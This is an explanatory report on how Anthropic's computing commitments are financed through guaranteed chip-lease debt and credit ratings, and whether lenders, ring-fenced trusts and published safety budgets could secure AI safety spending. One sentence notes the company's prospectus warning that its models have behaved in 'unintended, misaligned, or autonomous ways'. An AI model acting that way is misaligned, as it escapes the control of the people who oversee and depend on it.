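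For every $100 outstanding, roughly $72.50 is senior debt and $27.50 is junior. If the chips sell for $40, Broadcom adds $32.50, and the senior lenders get all their money back while the junior lenders get nothing. If the chips sell for $90, Broadcom pays nothing and the junior lenders recover $17.50. The senior lenders lose money only if Anthropic and Broadcom both fail to pay, and the junior lenders depend entirely on Anthropic and the chips.

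The interest rates in Big Sky show how lenders priced that difference. Both groups lent in the same month against the same chips and lease, but those who relied on Anthropic charged 2.75 percentage points more than those backed by Broadcom. The actual gap was slightly wider, because the junior lenders paid only 98 or 99 cents for each dollar of debt. Over five years, that discount would raise their return to around 9%.

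If junior lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, the extra 2.75% a year in interest would compensate them for a yearly default risk of roughly 4.6%. They probably estimated a lower risk, since part of the extra interest pays them for ranking behind the senior lenders and for holding debt that is hard to sell. Without the guarantee, the $24 billion tranche might have cost up to $660 million a year more in interest, which the vehicle would have had to recover through Anthropic's rent.

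By October, junior lenders wanted more than 10%. The junior layer in North Star is thicker, so its holders recover something once the chips fetch more than 72.5% of the debt, compared with about 87% in Big Sky. Other things being equal, that should have made the junior debt slightly safer and cheaper. Lenders had probably become more worried about Anthropic, though the vehicle also had to find buyers for four times as much junior debt, and market rates may have moved between the two deals.

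Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading banks to lend the senior part of North Star, according to ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Some of the banks hesitated shortly before the announcement, even though they had Broadcom's guarantee, and Tan spent a weekend in talks with their leaders. Those banks stayed in after getting higher interest rates and further assurances about the guarantee.

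Their caution was reasonable, because Broadcom could face large losses on both deals at once. Its two guarantees add up to about $72 billion. In March 2026, it also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes, which Anthropic can issue to pay part of its rent. The total is close to the $115 billion that Broadcom expects to earn from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, according to TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026). Moody's, one of the three largest rating agencies, called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase its risk.

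If Anthropic failed because customers had lost interest in AI, Broadcom would also have to pay while its own sales were falling and used chips were cheap. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA says Broadcom's chips are harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, says supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

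Broadcom accepts the risk because it sells more chips that way. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its own large buyers. Broadcom has more to lose from a disaster at Anthropic than any single lender and could insist on safety conditions, but it also profits when Anthropic expands quickly, which complicates its role as a check on the company.

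### Who stands behind OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI also relies on the credit of its suppliers. Nvidia and Broadcom have guaranteed billions of dollars in loans to companies that buy their hardware and rent it to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. In other cases, the supplier itself borrows. Oracle, the cloud company, sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, the same month newspapers reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from it. The bondholders' chances of repayment depended partly on whether OpenAI could pay Oracle.

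Meta has strong credit and acts as its own guarantor. In October 2025 it set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana, for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the campus on an initial four-year lease that it can extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, it has to compensate the investors up to a limit. S&P, another of the three largest agencies, rated the venture's bonds A+, well inside investment grade. Buyers of this debt had little need to judge how Meta's models behave, because its advertising business can pay the rent.

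As a separate company in 2025, xAI paid 12.5% interest on part of a $5 billion borrowing. It now belongs to SpaceX, which the large agencies rate as investment grade, and the group can draw on its rocket and satellite businesses as well as its AI models to repay lenders. Lenders' risk has fallen a great deal since 2025, but the merger itself did not make xAI's models safer.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

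The chip leases are part of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. The company has also agreed to buy $150 billion to $175 billion of capacity without a fixed dollar commitment, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion six months later.

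Older totals measure different things. A September figure of $518 billion comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus and covers six suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) describes another widely quoted figure, $807 billion, as a MarketWatch estimate that mixes fixed commitments with spending that may never happen.

Some suppliers' contracts bind Anthropic more firmly than others. Most of the terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The updated amount for SpaceX comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The amount for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, comes from a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

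| Supplier | Amount | Period | Whether Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | $161.2 billion | Five years | Only in a default |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after the initial periods |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No; similar terms to Google's |
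| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | To 2033 and 2034 | Unclear |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract and does not put it right |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Unclear | Unclear |

About 80% of the $518 billion, corresponding to the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share does not apply to the newer total. The SpaceX contract, for example, has grown from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion since September. Leaving that contract requires 90 days' notice, which would cost over $9 billion at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month.

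About half of the money, $447.5 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the first twelve months, and the remainder averages about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in October was running at $81 billion a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), so sales have to keep growing just to cover these contracts, before salaries and other expenses. The other half, about $453 billion, is spread over the 15 years to 2045, or roughly $30 billion a year.

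Lenders had trouble seeing all this before the prospectus came out. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors pieced together some of Anthropic's obligations from other companies' filings. SpaceX's prospectus, for instance, showed Anthropic's monthly payments, and a filing by the data centre company TeraWulf showed a 20-year lease in Kentucky. The press valued Anthropic's deal with the cloud company CoreWeave at $6.8 billion. That deal appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

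### What credit ratings measure

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P and Fitch use a scale from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has already defaulted, and Moody's uses its own letters. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, and everything below it is speculative grade, or junk. A junk rating means the agency sees a much higher risk of default, not that it expects one.

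A rating of BB+ instead of BBB- limits who can lend. Regulators generally require insurers to hold more capital against junk debt, and many pension funds have rules that restrict or forbid buying it. The usual buyers are specialist bond funds, hedge funds and private credit funds such as Blackstone's, which accept more risk for higher interest. NDTV Profit puts the American junk bond market at about $1.7 trillion, compared with $8.6 trillion for investment-grade corporate bonds.

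Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one notch below investment grade, with a positive outlook, meaning that an upgrade is more likely than a downgrade. The rating concerned the junior debt in Big Sky. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion*, KBRA's analysts had figures for revenue and adjusted operating income and Anthropic's own forecasts, but too little data for a full financial model, so they used a system of risk scores. They also had no details of the $42 billion in notes that Anthropic could issue to Broadcom. KBRA later gave the junior debt in North Star the same rating, while Morningstar DBRS, another smaller agency, rated it one notch lower at BB.

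Moody's, S&P and Fitch had still not published ratings for Anthropic in the week after its listing. Forecasters had thought it could reach investment grade by the end of 2026, but bond managers now expect a rating in the double-B range. Blackstone told investors in North Star to expect the same, based on advice from the agencies.

Anthropic's cash supports a better credit rating, but its contracts count against it. Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bonds at Impax Asset Management, thinks the balance sheet would support an investment-grade rating at today's level of debt. He expects the decision to depend on how the rating agencies view the schedule of commitments, the company's short history and its circular relationships with suppliers, who are also shareholders and lenders.

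A loss-making company can get an investment-grade rating, as SpaceX did. Moody's rated it Baa1 and S&P BBB+, both two notches above the lowest investment grade, and Fitch rated it BBB, one notch above, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. SpaceX had $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities, as well as businesses outside AI. Investors were less impressed, and the $25 billion of bonds it sold in June 2026 immediately fell in price.

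GlobalCapital warns that the rating agencies may be too generous, as they were with mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis. It cites a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying for investment-grade ratings for Anthropic and OpenAI. Borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate them, so the agencies have a reason to please both the borrowers and the banks that bring them in. But critics have pointed out the risks of AI lending much more openly than they did with mortgages, so an agency that ignored those warnings would struggle to claim it didn't know.

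### The credit line that depends on a rating

Ratings already affect one of Anthropic's loans. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed in September 2026 to lend the company up to $15 billion on request over five years. Anthropic's first large credit line, in 2025, was for $2.5 billion, and OpenAI obtained one for $4 billion in October 2024, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*.

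The interest on the $15 billion line depends on Anthropic's rating. With an A rating, the company would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and with BBB- it would pay 1.25 points. The banks also hold guarantees and claims on assets as security, and will release both if at least two of the three large agencies give Anthropic an investment-grade rating. An upgrade would therefore save some interest and let the company pledge those assets to someone else.

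On a fully drawn credit line, an A rating saves only $75 million a year compared with a BBB- rating. That is less than Anthropic spent on running the company in an average day in the first nine months of 2026, which was about $126 million.

### Whether credit markets reward safety

People sometimes hope that lenders will press developers to be careful, since most shareholders cannot. They argue that a serious incident would make a developer less able to repay, so lenders would study its safety practices and either charge careless companies more or write safety conditions into their loans. Developers would then become more careful in order to borrow cheaply. The argument requires all of these steps to be true.

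A serious incident could hurt a developer's ability to repay, because governments might stop sales of a model, customers might leave, and injured people might sue. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Fitch cut the company's rating six notches in one day because of the expected costs. Anthropic begins the risk factors in its prospectus with a warning that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Smaller incidents may not worry lenders much, though. Anthropic also mentions recent cybersecurity incidents in the prospectus, but its revenue still rose 47% in the third quarter.

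The incentive is also limited, because a fund that lends $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion plus interest, even if the accident does $100 billion of damage to other people. thezvi notes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically, so a lender gains nothing by charging for that risk. The legal structure of a chip lease weakens the incentive further, because victims of an accident could claim against Anthropic but not normally against the vehicle's chips. Lenders would keep their collateral while the victims competed for what was left.

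Lenders also probably cannot judge how safe a developer is. According to The Paypers, the investors in Big Sky did not even get early access to Anthropic's financial accounts. Since October they have had the prospectus, with 93 pages of risk factors, and developers publish test results for their models. But a credit analyst would need technical help to tell a strong safety test from a weak one, and companies choose much of what they publish.

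Rating agencies could in principle do this work for everyone. They have learned to assess unfamiliar technical risks before. Moody's lowered its outlook for the credit bureau Equifax in 2019 because of the costs of a data breach, although the breach was almost two years old by then. A private rating helps other lenders less. KBRA says it applies the same methods to private ratings as to public ones but sends the report only to the party that hired it, so any conclusions about safety would not reach the wider market.

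Anthropic's borrowing has no publicly known safety terms. The interest on the credit line depends on credit ratings, the rates in Big Sky depend on who guarantees the debt, and Broadcom's promise in North Star depends on the price of used chips. None of the published accounts of these deals describes a lender asking for a safety test or an outside inspection, or offering a lower rate for a safer model. The published reasons for KBRA's rating are all financial. Ordinary loan terms might still help a little. Many loan agreements let a bank refuse to lend more after a severe setback to the borrower's business, and a disaster involving a model could count as one. Such a clause protects the bank's money after a disaster but does little to prevent one.

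The banks' hesitation over North Star is the best evidence of what worried lenders do. Broadcom needed more than $40 billion from them and the announcement was days away, so they had real bargaining power, which they used to get higher rates and a firmer guarantee. That guarantee makes safety less of a concern for them. Of the $98 billion in the two deals, about $22.5 billion is junior debt, whose lenders depend on Anthropic to pay, while the other lenders can assess Broadcom instead.

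Supporters of the argument could reply that access to money matters more to a developer than the interest rate. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that capacity could arrive late or not at all if that financing became scarce. Dario Amodei has said he hopes for an investment-grade rating, which would give the company access to a debt market about five times as large as the one for junk-rated borrowers. If Moody's or S&P made better safety practices a condition of an upgrade, Anthropic would have a strong reason to adopt them. But analysts mostly describe other ways to earn a better rating, such as steadier profits and a longer record of growth.

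The one known loan term that depends on how Anthropic runs its business could also penalize caution. The notes it can issue to Broadcom carry 9% interest, but if the company misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the holder can convert the debt into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. A developer that held back a profitable model for safety reasons could miss such a target and have to pay the higher rate.

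## What it takes for money to be ring-fenced

Ring-fencing money or assets means separating them so that they can be used only for a stated purpose and other claimants cannot take them. The vehicles that own Anthropic's chips ring-fence assets for lenders, and a developer could protect money for safety in a similar way. A company that keeps $1 billion in a bank account labelled "safety" has separated the money but not ring-fenced it, because managers can still spend it on marketing and creditors can still claim it.

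### From a stated intention to an independent trust

The loosest arrangement is an earmark, where a company states that it intends to spend money on a purpose but can change that plan by itself. For example, a chief executive might announce $1 billion for safety research over five years. A budget line is slightly firmer because managers can use it to hire people, but whoever approved the budget can cut it next quarter.

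A wholly owned subsidiary is a separate company whose shares all belong to the developer. Money paid into it is the subsidiary's legal property, so the developer's managers cannot spend it directly. But the developer chooses the subsidiary's directors, who can send the money back.

A contractual promise gives someone outside the company a right to the money. If a developer signs a contract to give a university $100 million over five years, the university can sue for any payment the developer misses. Until each payment is due, the cash stays in the developer's accounts with the rest of its money.

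In an escrow account, a neutral agent, often a bank, holds the money and pays it out when the conditions in a written agreement are met. This suits a single payment that depends on a clearly defined event. If the event never happens, the money usually goes back to whoever paid it in.

Trustees of an independent trust become the legal owners of the money and must use it for the purpose or people named in the trust deed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a voting share for choosing directors, not a fund for safety work.

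The table runs from the easiest arrangement to undo to the hardest. Insolvency means that a company cannot pay its debts.

| Arrangement | Who can redirect the money | Can the company reverse it alone? | Can creditors reach it in insolvency? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earmark | Management | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Budget line | Management or the board | Yes | Yes | The board |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Directors whom the developer appoints | Yes | Yes, after the subsidiary's own debts | Nobody outside the group |
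| Contractual promise | The company and the other party together | No, but it can break the contract and pay damages | Yes; the other party queues with the other creditors | The other party |
| Escrow account | The parties together | No | Usually only what is due back to the company | The parties |
| Independent trust | Trustees, within the deed | No, if it gave up the power to change the deed | Normally not | The beneficiaries or, for a charitable trust, a state attorney general |

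### Five tests

The name of an arrangement is a poor guide to its strength. A trust whose deed lets the company replace the trustees whenever it likes protects less than a good contract does. Five questions give a better answer:

1. Is the amount fixed, and in what unit?
2. Who can release or redirect the money?
3. Can the company reverse the arrangement?
4. Can creditors reach the money in insolvency?
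5. Who can enforce the arrangement?

A developer can set aside resources for safety in dollars or in hours of chip time. If an hour on an AI chip costs $2, a $5 billion fund would buy 2.5 billion hours, but only about 1.7 billion if the price rose to $3. Researchers promised chip hours would not have to worry about the price, but they would depend on the developer still having the chips.

A developer can also promise shares, as Anthropic did with its Public Benefit Fund. About 60 million Anthropic shares would be worth $5 billion at the listing price of $83. If an accident involving a model halved the share price, they would be worth $2.5 billion just when safety work was most needed, and in a bankruptcy they would probably be worth nothing.

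### Nuclear decommissioning funds

The owner of an American nuclear power plant must pay to dismantle the reactor and deal with its radioactive material after the plant has stopped earning money. By then the owner may have spent its cash elsewhere or gone bankrupt, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires the owner to arrange the funding before the plant starts operating.

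The minimum amount comes from a formula in the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common American type, with a heat output of P megawatts between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in January 1986 dollars is:

$75 million + ($8,800 × P)

A 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs $101.4 million in 1986 dollars. The owner multiplies this by 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B measure how far the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste have risen since 1986. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial ten times as much, the multiplier is 4.54 and the minimum is about $460 million, which is within the range of $280 million to $612 million per plant given in the NRC's *Financial Assurance for Decommissioning*. Owners must update the amount every year so that inflation does not erode it.

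A nuclear plant's owner can pay the full cost of decommissioning into a fund before the plant opens or build up the fund over time. Either way, a government agency or a regulated institution, such as a bank's trust department, must hold the money in an account separate from the owner's assets and outside the owner's administrative control. Until decommissioning begins, anyone withdrawing money for anything other than the fund's running costs must give the NRC 30 working days' notice, and the NRC can block the payment by objecting.

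The terms are stricter for owners whose electricity prices are not regulated. They cannot direct the fund's investments day to day, and the fund cannot buy their own securities or those of other nuclear operators, except for limited holdings through broad funds. A trust full of an AI developer's own shares would fail that rule. According to the Federal Register (2002), the US government's journal of new rules, the NRC tightened its terms in 2002, after some owners were freed from price regulation, to make sure the money would be available for its intended purpose.

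The NRC also accepts some alternatives to cash:

- **Insurance or a bank's guarantee.** If the provider cancels and the owner doesn't find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of the notice, the provider must pay the full amount into a trust before the cover ends.
- **A company guarantee.** A parent company can promise to pay if it passes a test of its finances. An owner without a controlling parent can guarantee its own costs on similar terms, which is weaker because the guarantor would fail at the same time as the owner.
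- **Contracts with electricity buyers.** The buyers must pay the decommissioning costs even if the plant stops running.
- **A statement of intent.** For a power reactor, this is enough only if the owner is part of the federal government.

Reactor owners have generally met the requirements. NRC staff found adequate funds for every reactor in the 2021 review, according to Mondaq's *NRC Staff Issues Findings From 2021 Decommissioning Status Reports*. Three reactors in Illinois fell short in 2015 but met the minimum by 2017, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018). Owners report every two years, and the NRC treats shortfalls between reports as "temporary lapses". If a report reveals a shortfall, the owner has until the next report to correct it. This approach is reasonable for a plant with decades left to run but would be risky for a company that could run out of cash within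 a year.

A bigger criticism is that the minimum leaves out the removal of spent fuel and non-radioactive buildings. The investment consultancy Callan's *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts* compares the formula's total of $44 billion in 2020 with more than $85 billion in estimates for the individual sites, and attributes most of the gap to spent fuel and site restoration. At the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan, the trust shrank by about $150 million in two years, which its owner attributed to moving money towards spent fuel work, but the plant still passed the NRC's test. A fund can therefore be well protected but too small if the rules define its purpose narrowly.

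### Retail banking in large British banks

In British banking, ring-fencing protects a working business rather than a sum of money. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, an independent commission recommended separating ordinary banking from investment banking, so that trading losses could not cut people off from their accounts. Parliament passed the law in 2013, and it took full effect in 2019. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) lists five groups with ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. The main threshold for having to ring-fence is now £35 billion of core deposits, which come mostly from households and small businesses.

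A ring-fenced bank still belongs to its group. A subsidiary alone offers weak protection, but regulation makes it much stronger. *Ring-fenced Bodies*, part of the rulebook of the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), requires at least half of the bank's directors, not counting the chair, to be independent. No more than a third may be employees or directors of the rest of the group. The bank must deal with the group at arm's length, on the terms it would give a stranger, and must notify the PRA before paying it a dividend. It must also avoid relying on the group for income as far as practicable.

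The PRA can fine a bank that breaks these rules. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, it can also restructure the whole group if the ring-fenced bank cannot make its own decisions or could not keep its core services running if another part of the group became insolvent. A developer's safety subsidiary has no comparable outside protector, and its parent could replace the directors without anyone else's approval.

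Banking groups have a strong reason to want ring-fenced money back. HM Treasury cites research finding that retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than funding from financial markets between 2010 and 2019. That difference would save about £70 million a year on £10 billion of funding. Some banks asked the government to let this funding move more freely to the rest of the group. The government refused in May 2026 because the change would make the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group more dependent on each other, and core services would be harder to maintain in a failure.

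However, the government has made an exception to ring-fencing before. When HSBC bought the British arm of the failed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, ministers gave HSBC's ring-fenced bank an exemption so that it could fund its new subsidiary on easier terms than an unrelated borrower would get. The bank provided over £2 billion within days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Amendments of the Law (Resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited)* (2023). The exemption was probably sensible, since the rescue needed no public money, as a minister pointed out in Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament. But it also shows that a government can quickly change a legal separation that a company could not change by itself.

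Lawyers at A&O Shearman argue in *UK Ring-fencing Reform* (2026) that ring-fencing diverts investment and makes British banks less competitive, and that later banking rules have largely achieved its purpose. *To ring-fence or not to ring-fence retail banking?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports defenders' view that it protects financial stability and keeps funding cheaper for British borrowers. No group with a ring-fenced bank has collapsed since the rules took effect, so the separation has not yet faced its hardest test.

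### What happens to $5 billion

Suppose an American AI developer sets aside $5 billion for safety. It later goes bankrupt with $50 billion of unsecured debt and $20 billion of assets, including the $5 billion if nobody has spent it.

If the money is only in a budget, managers who change their minds can move it to a new training run, needing at most a board vote. The safety researchers have no right to the rest of the budget, even if they lose their jobs. In the bankruptcy, the $5 billion is part of the company's assets. Creditors share $20 billion, or 40 cents for each dollar they are owed, and nothing remains for future safety work.

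Putting the money in a wholly owned company slows the managers down. Its directors might refuse to return the cash, but the developer can replace them with directors who will pay it out as a dividend, as long as they leave enough to cover the subsidiary's own debts. In the bankruptcy, the people running the process can sell the developer's shares in the subsidiary or use them to close it down. If the subsidiary owes $500 million to its own staff and suppliers, they are paid first. The other $4.5 billion goes to the developer's creditors, who then share $19.5 billion in total and get 39 cents per dollar owed.

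With an independent trust, managers can ask for the money back, but the trustees must refuse if the request doesn't fit the purpose in the deed. Creditors share only the remaining $15 billion and get 30 cents per dollar. The trustees still have $5 billion, and could use some of it to guard the model's weights while the bankrupt company looks for a buyer. Lenders get 10 cents per dollar less than with the budget, so they would probably charge more once they knew about the trust, or make the developer promise not to set one up.

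The developer has to fund the trust early, because American bankruptcy law generally lets a court recover money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it filed, and state laws often cover a longer period. The developer also has to give the money up completely. If the trust deed returns any unspent money to the company, creditors can claim the company's right to that money.

Even with a sound trust, managers can offset the trustees' spending by cutting the company's own safety budget. If the trustees spend $1 billion a year on safety research and managers cut that budget by $1 billion, the total stays the same. The trustees could make their payments conditional on the company keeping up its own spending, but they would need reliable figures on it, which developers do not normally publish.

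### Whether locked money can follow a changing risk

The main objection to ring-fencing is that nobody knows which dangers will matter most in five years. Suppose the deed of the $5 billion trust allows only research on biological weapons, and the next models pose a much greater danger through hacking. The trustees could not spend the money on that danger, while a company with the same sum in its budget could redirect it quickly. Decommissioning a reactor is easier to plan for because engineers know roughly what it involves.

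British banking has had a milder version of this problem. In 2022, an independent review led by Keith Skeoch found that ring-fencing had made the large retail banks more resilient. But it found the regime "unresponsive and static", because most of the details were in legislation and even small updates needed time from ministers and Parliament.

Someone other than the company can have the power to adapt the rules. The NRC can approve a new funding method if it gives equivalent assurance, and can judge proposed withdrawals case by case. The British government plans to keep the core of ring-fencing in law and move much of the detail into the PRA's rulebook, where the regulator can adjust it for a particular bank. This requires a new law, and the bill had passed the House of Lords but was still in the Commons in late November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets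 Bill* (2026).

An AI developer could write a similar deed. It would state a broad purpose, such as reducing the risk of serious harm from advanced AI, and let the trustees choose the projects. The company could propose a change of direction but not make one. For large changes, the deed could require 30 working days' notice to an outside body with the power to object, as in the nuclear rules.

This answers most of the objection, but it exposes the people with discretion to lobbying. In July 2026 HM Treasury published a consultation on letting ring-fenced banks do some business that the rules currently forbid, up to a limit of 10% of their assets, weighted for credit risk. The government says this could provide up to £80 billion of new financing. The change may well help the economy, but the banks asked for looser rules, and depositors had no comparable campaign to keep the rules strict. An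 AI company would press its trustees in the same way whenever it was short of money.

Trustees would also find it harder than the NRC does to judge what they are told. The NRC has its own inspectors and can demand information by law, while trustees would have only the rights in the trust deed. They would need their own technical staff and access to the developer's models and test results. The developer should grant that access when it hands over the money, because it will have little reason to do so later.

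## Budgets for safety research

A developer can state a safety budget in dollars, staff or computing power, or as a share of its research, and each gives a different picture of the same work. Trustees who wanted to check that a developer was keeping up its safety spending would therefore first have to agree with the company on a unit. Most developers publish no figure. OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, when it committed a fifth of its computing power, and Anthropic published the most detailed measurement in September 2026.

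### Dollars, people, chips and papers

Stating safety budgets in dollars makes them easy to compare with other spending, but dollars measure the cost of research rather than the amount done. Developers pay researchers partly in shares, so a rising share price can double the cost of a safety team that does the same work as before. Automation, by contrast, can add research that hardly shows up in a dollar budget. In April 2026 Anthropic described giving nine AI agents an open-ended safety research problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the performance gap on the task. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

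Staff counts show how many people are in a position to notice a problem and object to a release. But researchers without chips cannot test a large model, and a team's growth means little unless outsiders know how fast the company is growing. Members of Google DeepMind's safety team wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% in the previous year. If the rest of the company had grown by 50%, the team's share of the staff would have fallen.

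Headcount also accounts for less of the research as AI systems do more of it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, which is the share that goes to computing and equipment rather than people. As that share rises, a safety team's size becomes a weaker measure of its resources.

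Compute measures the work of AI agents but not work that depends on human judgement, such as examining whether the argument for a model's safety is sound. A safety team's share of compute can also fall when the company starts a large training run, even if the team has as many chips as before.

Outsiders can count publications without a company's help. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model sort them by title. Safety's share had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI, which surprised him. Readers soon pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic site that carries much of its alignment work, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share. Developers also keep secret most research that makes their best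 models more capable, so published papers can't show how a company divides its effort. Finke himself called the link between his measure and what he wanted to know dubious.

### What a percentage has to specify

A percentage is hard to interpret unless the developer explains what counts as safety work, what total the percentage is based on, which period it covers and who classified the work. The choice of total alone can make a large difference. The table below applies one figure to the whole first half of 2026, Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute went to safety. With the costs that Tom's Hardware took or estimated from the prospectus, that gives about $356 million.

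| Total for January to June 2026 | $ billion | $356 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 5.93 | 6.0% |
| All compute | 8.95 | 4.0% |
| All operating expenses | 16.98 | 2.1% |

The dollar figure is rough, because Anthropic measured a single week in July and may define research compute differently from Tom's Hardware. The figure also leaves out safety researchers' pay. Still, a company could truthfully report 6%, 4% or 2% for the same computing, and a reader who compared its 6% with a rival's 4% might misjudge which company did more.

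### Anthropic's measurement

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), this included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

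Soni reports for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so the company calls its estimate of the share spent on safety conservative. If another 10% of the computing had served both purposes equally, counting half of it as safety would have raised the estimate to 11%. Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model and that some of it relies more on human expertise.

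Press accounts disagree about a second figure, 12%. Soni, Infobae, Business Today and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* report that safety received about 12% of the compute for AI-run research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports instead that AI-run research used 12% of all research compute. The first reading is very probably right, because four outlets give it and it fits Ghaffary's looser statement, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that safety received 6 to 12% depending on the type of research. EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks after the others.

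Under the first interpretation, safety's share of compute was twice as high in AI-driven research as in research overall. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the compute, safety would have received 4% of the rest. Large training runs probably explain much of the difference, since they use enormous amounts of compute and mostly advance capabilities.

A single week is a small sample. It may fall during a big training run, which lowers the share, or between two runs, which raises it. Anthropic also did the sorting itself. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, which would make later estimates more reliable. It expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together, but it has not promised a minimum.

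Anthropic told investors less in its draft prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, than it told readers of its post. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety. It gave no amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Shareholders would need that figure every quarter to know whether the company was cutting its safety work in a bad quarter.

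### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the four years.

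Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. A few days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20%. OpenAI had not strictly broken its promise, since it still had three years to deliver, but it had closed the team that was supposed to use most of the compute.

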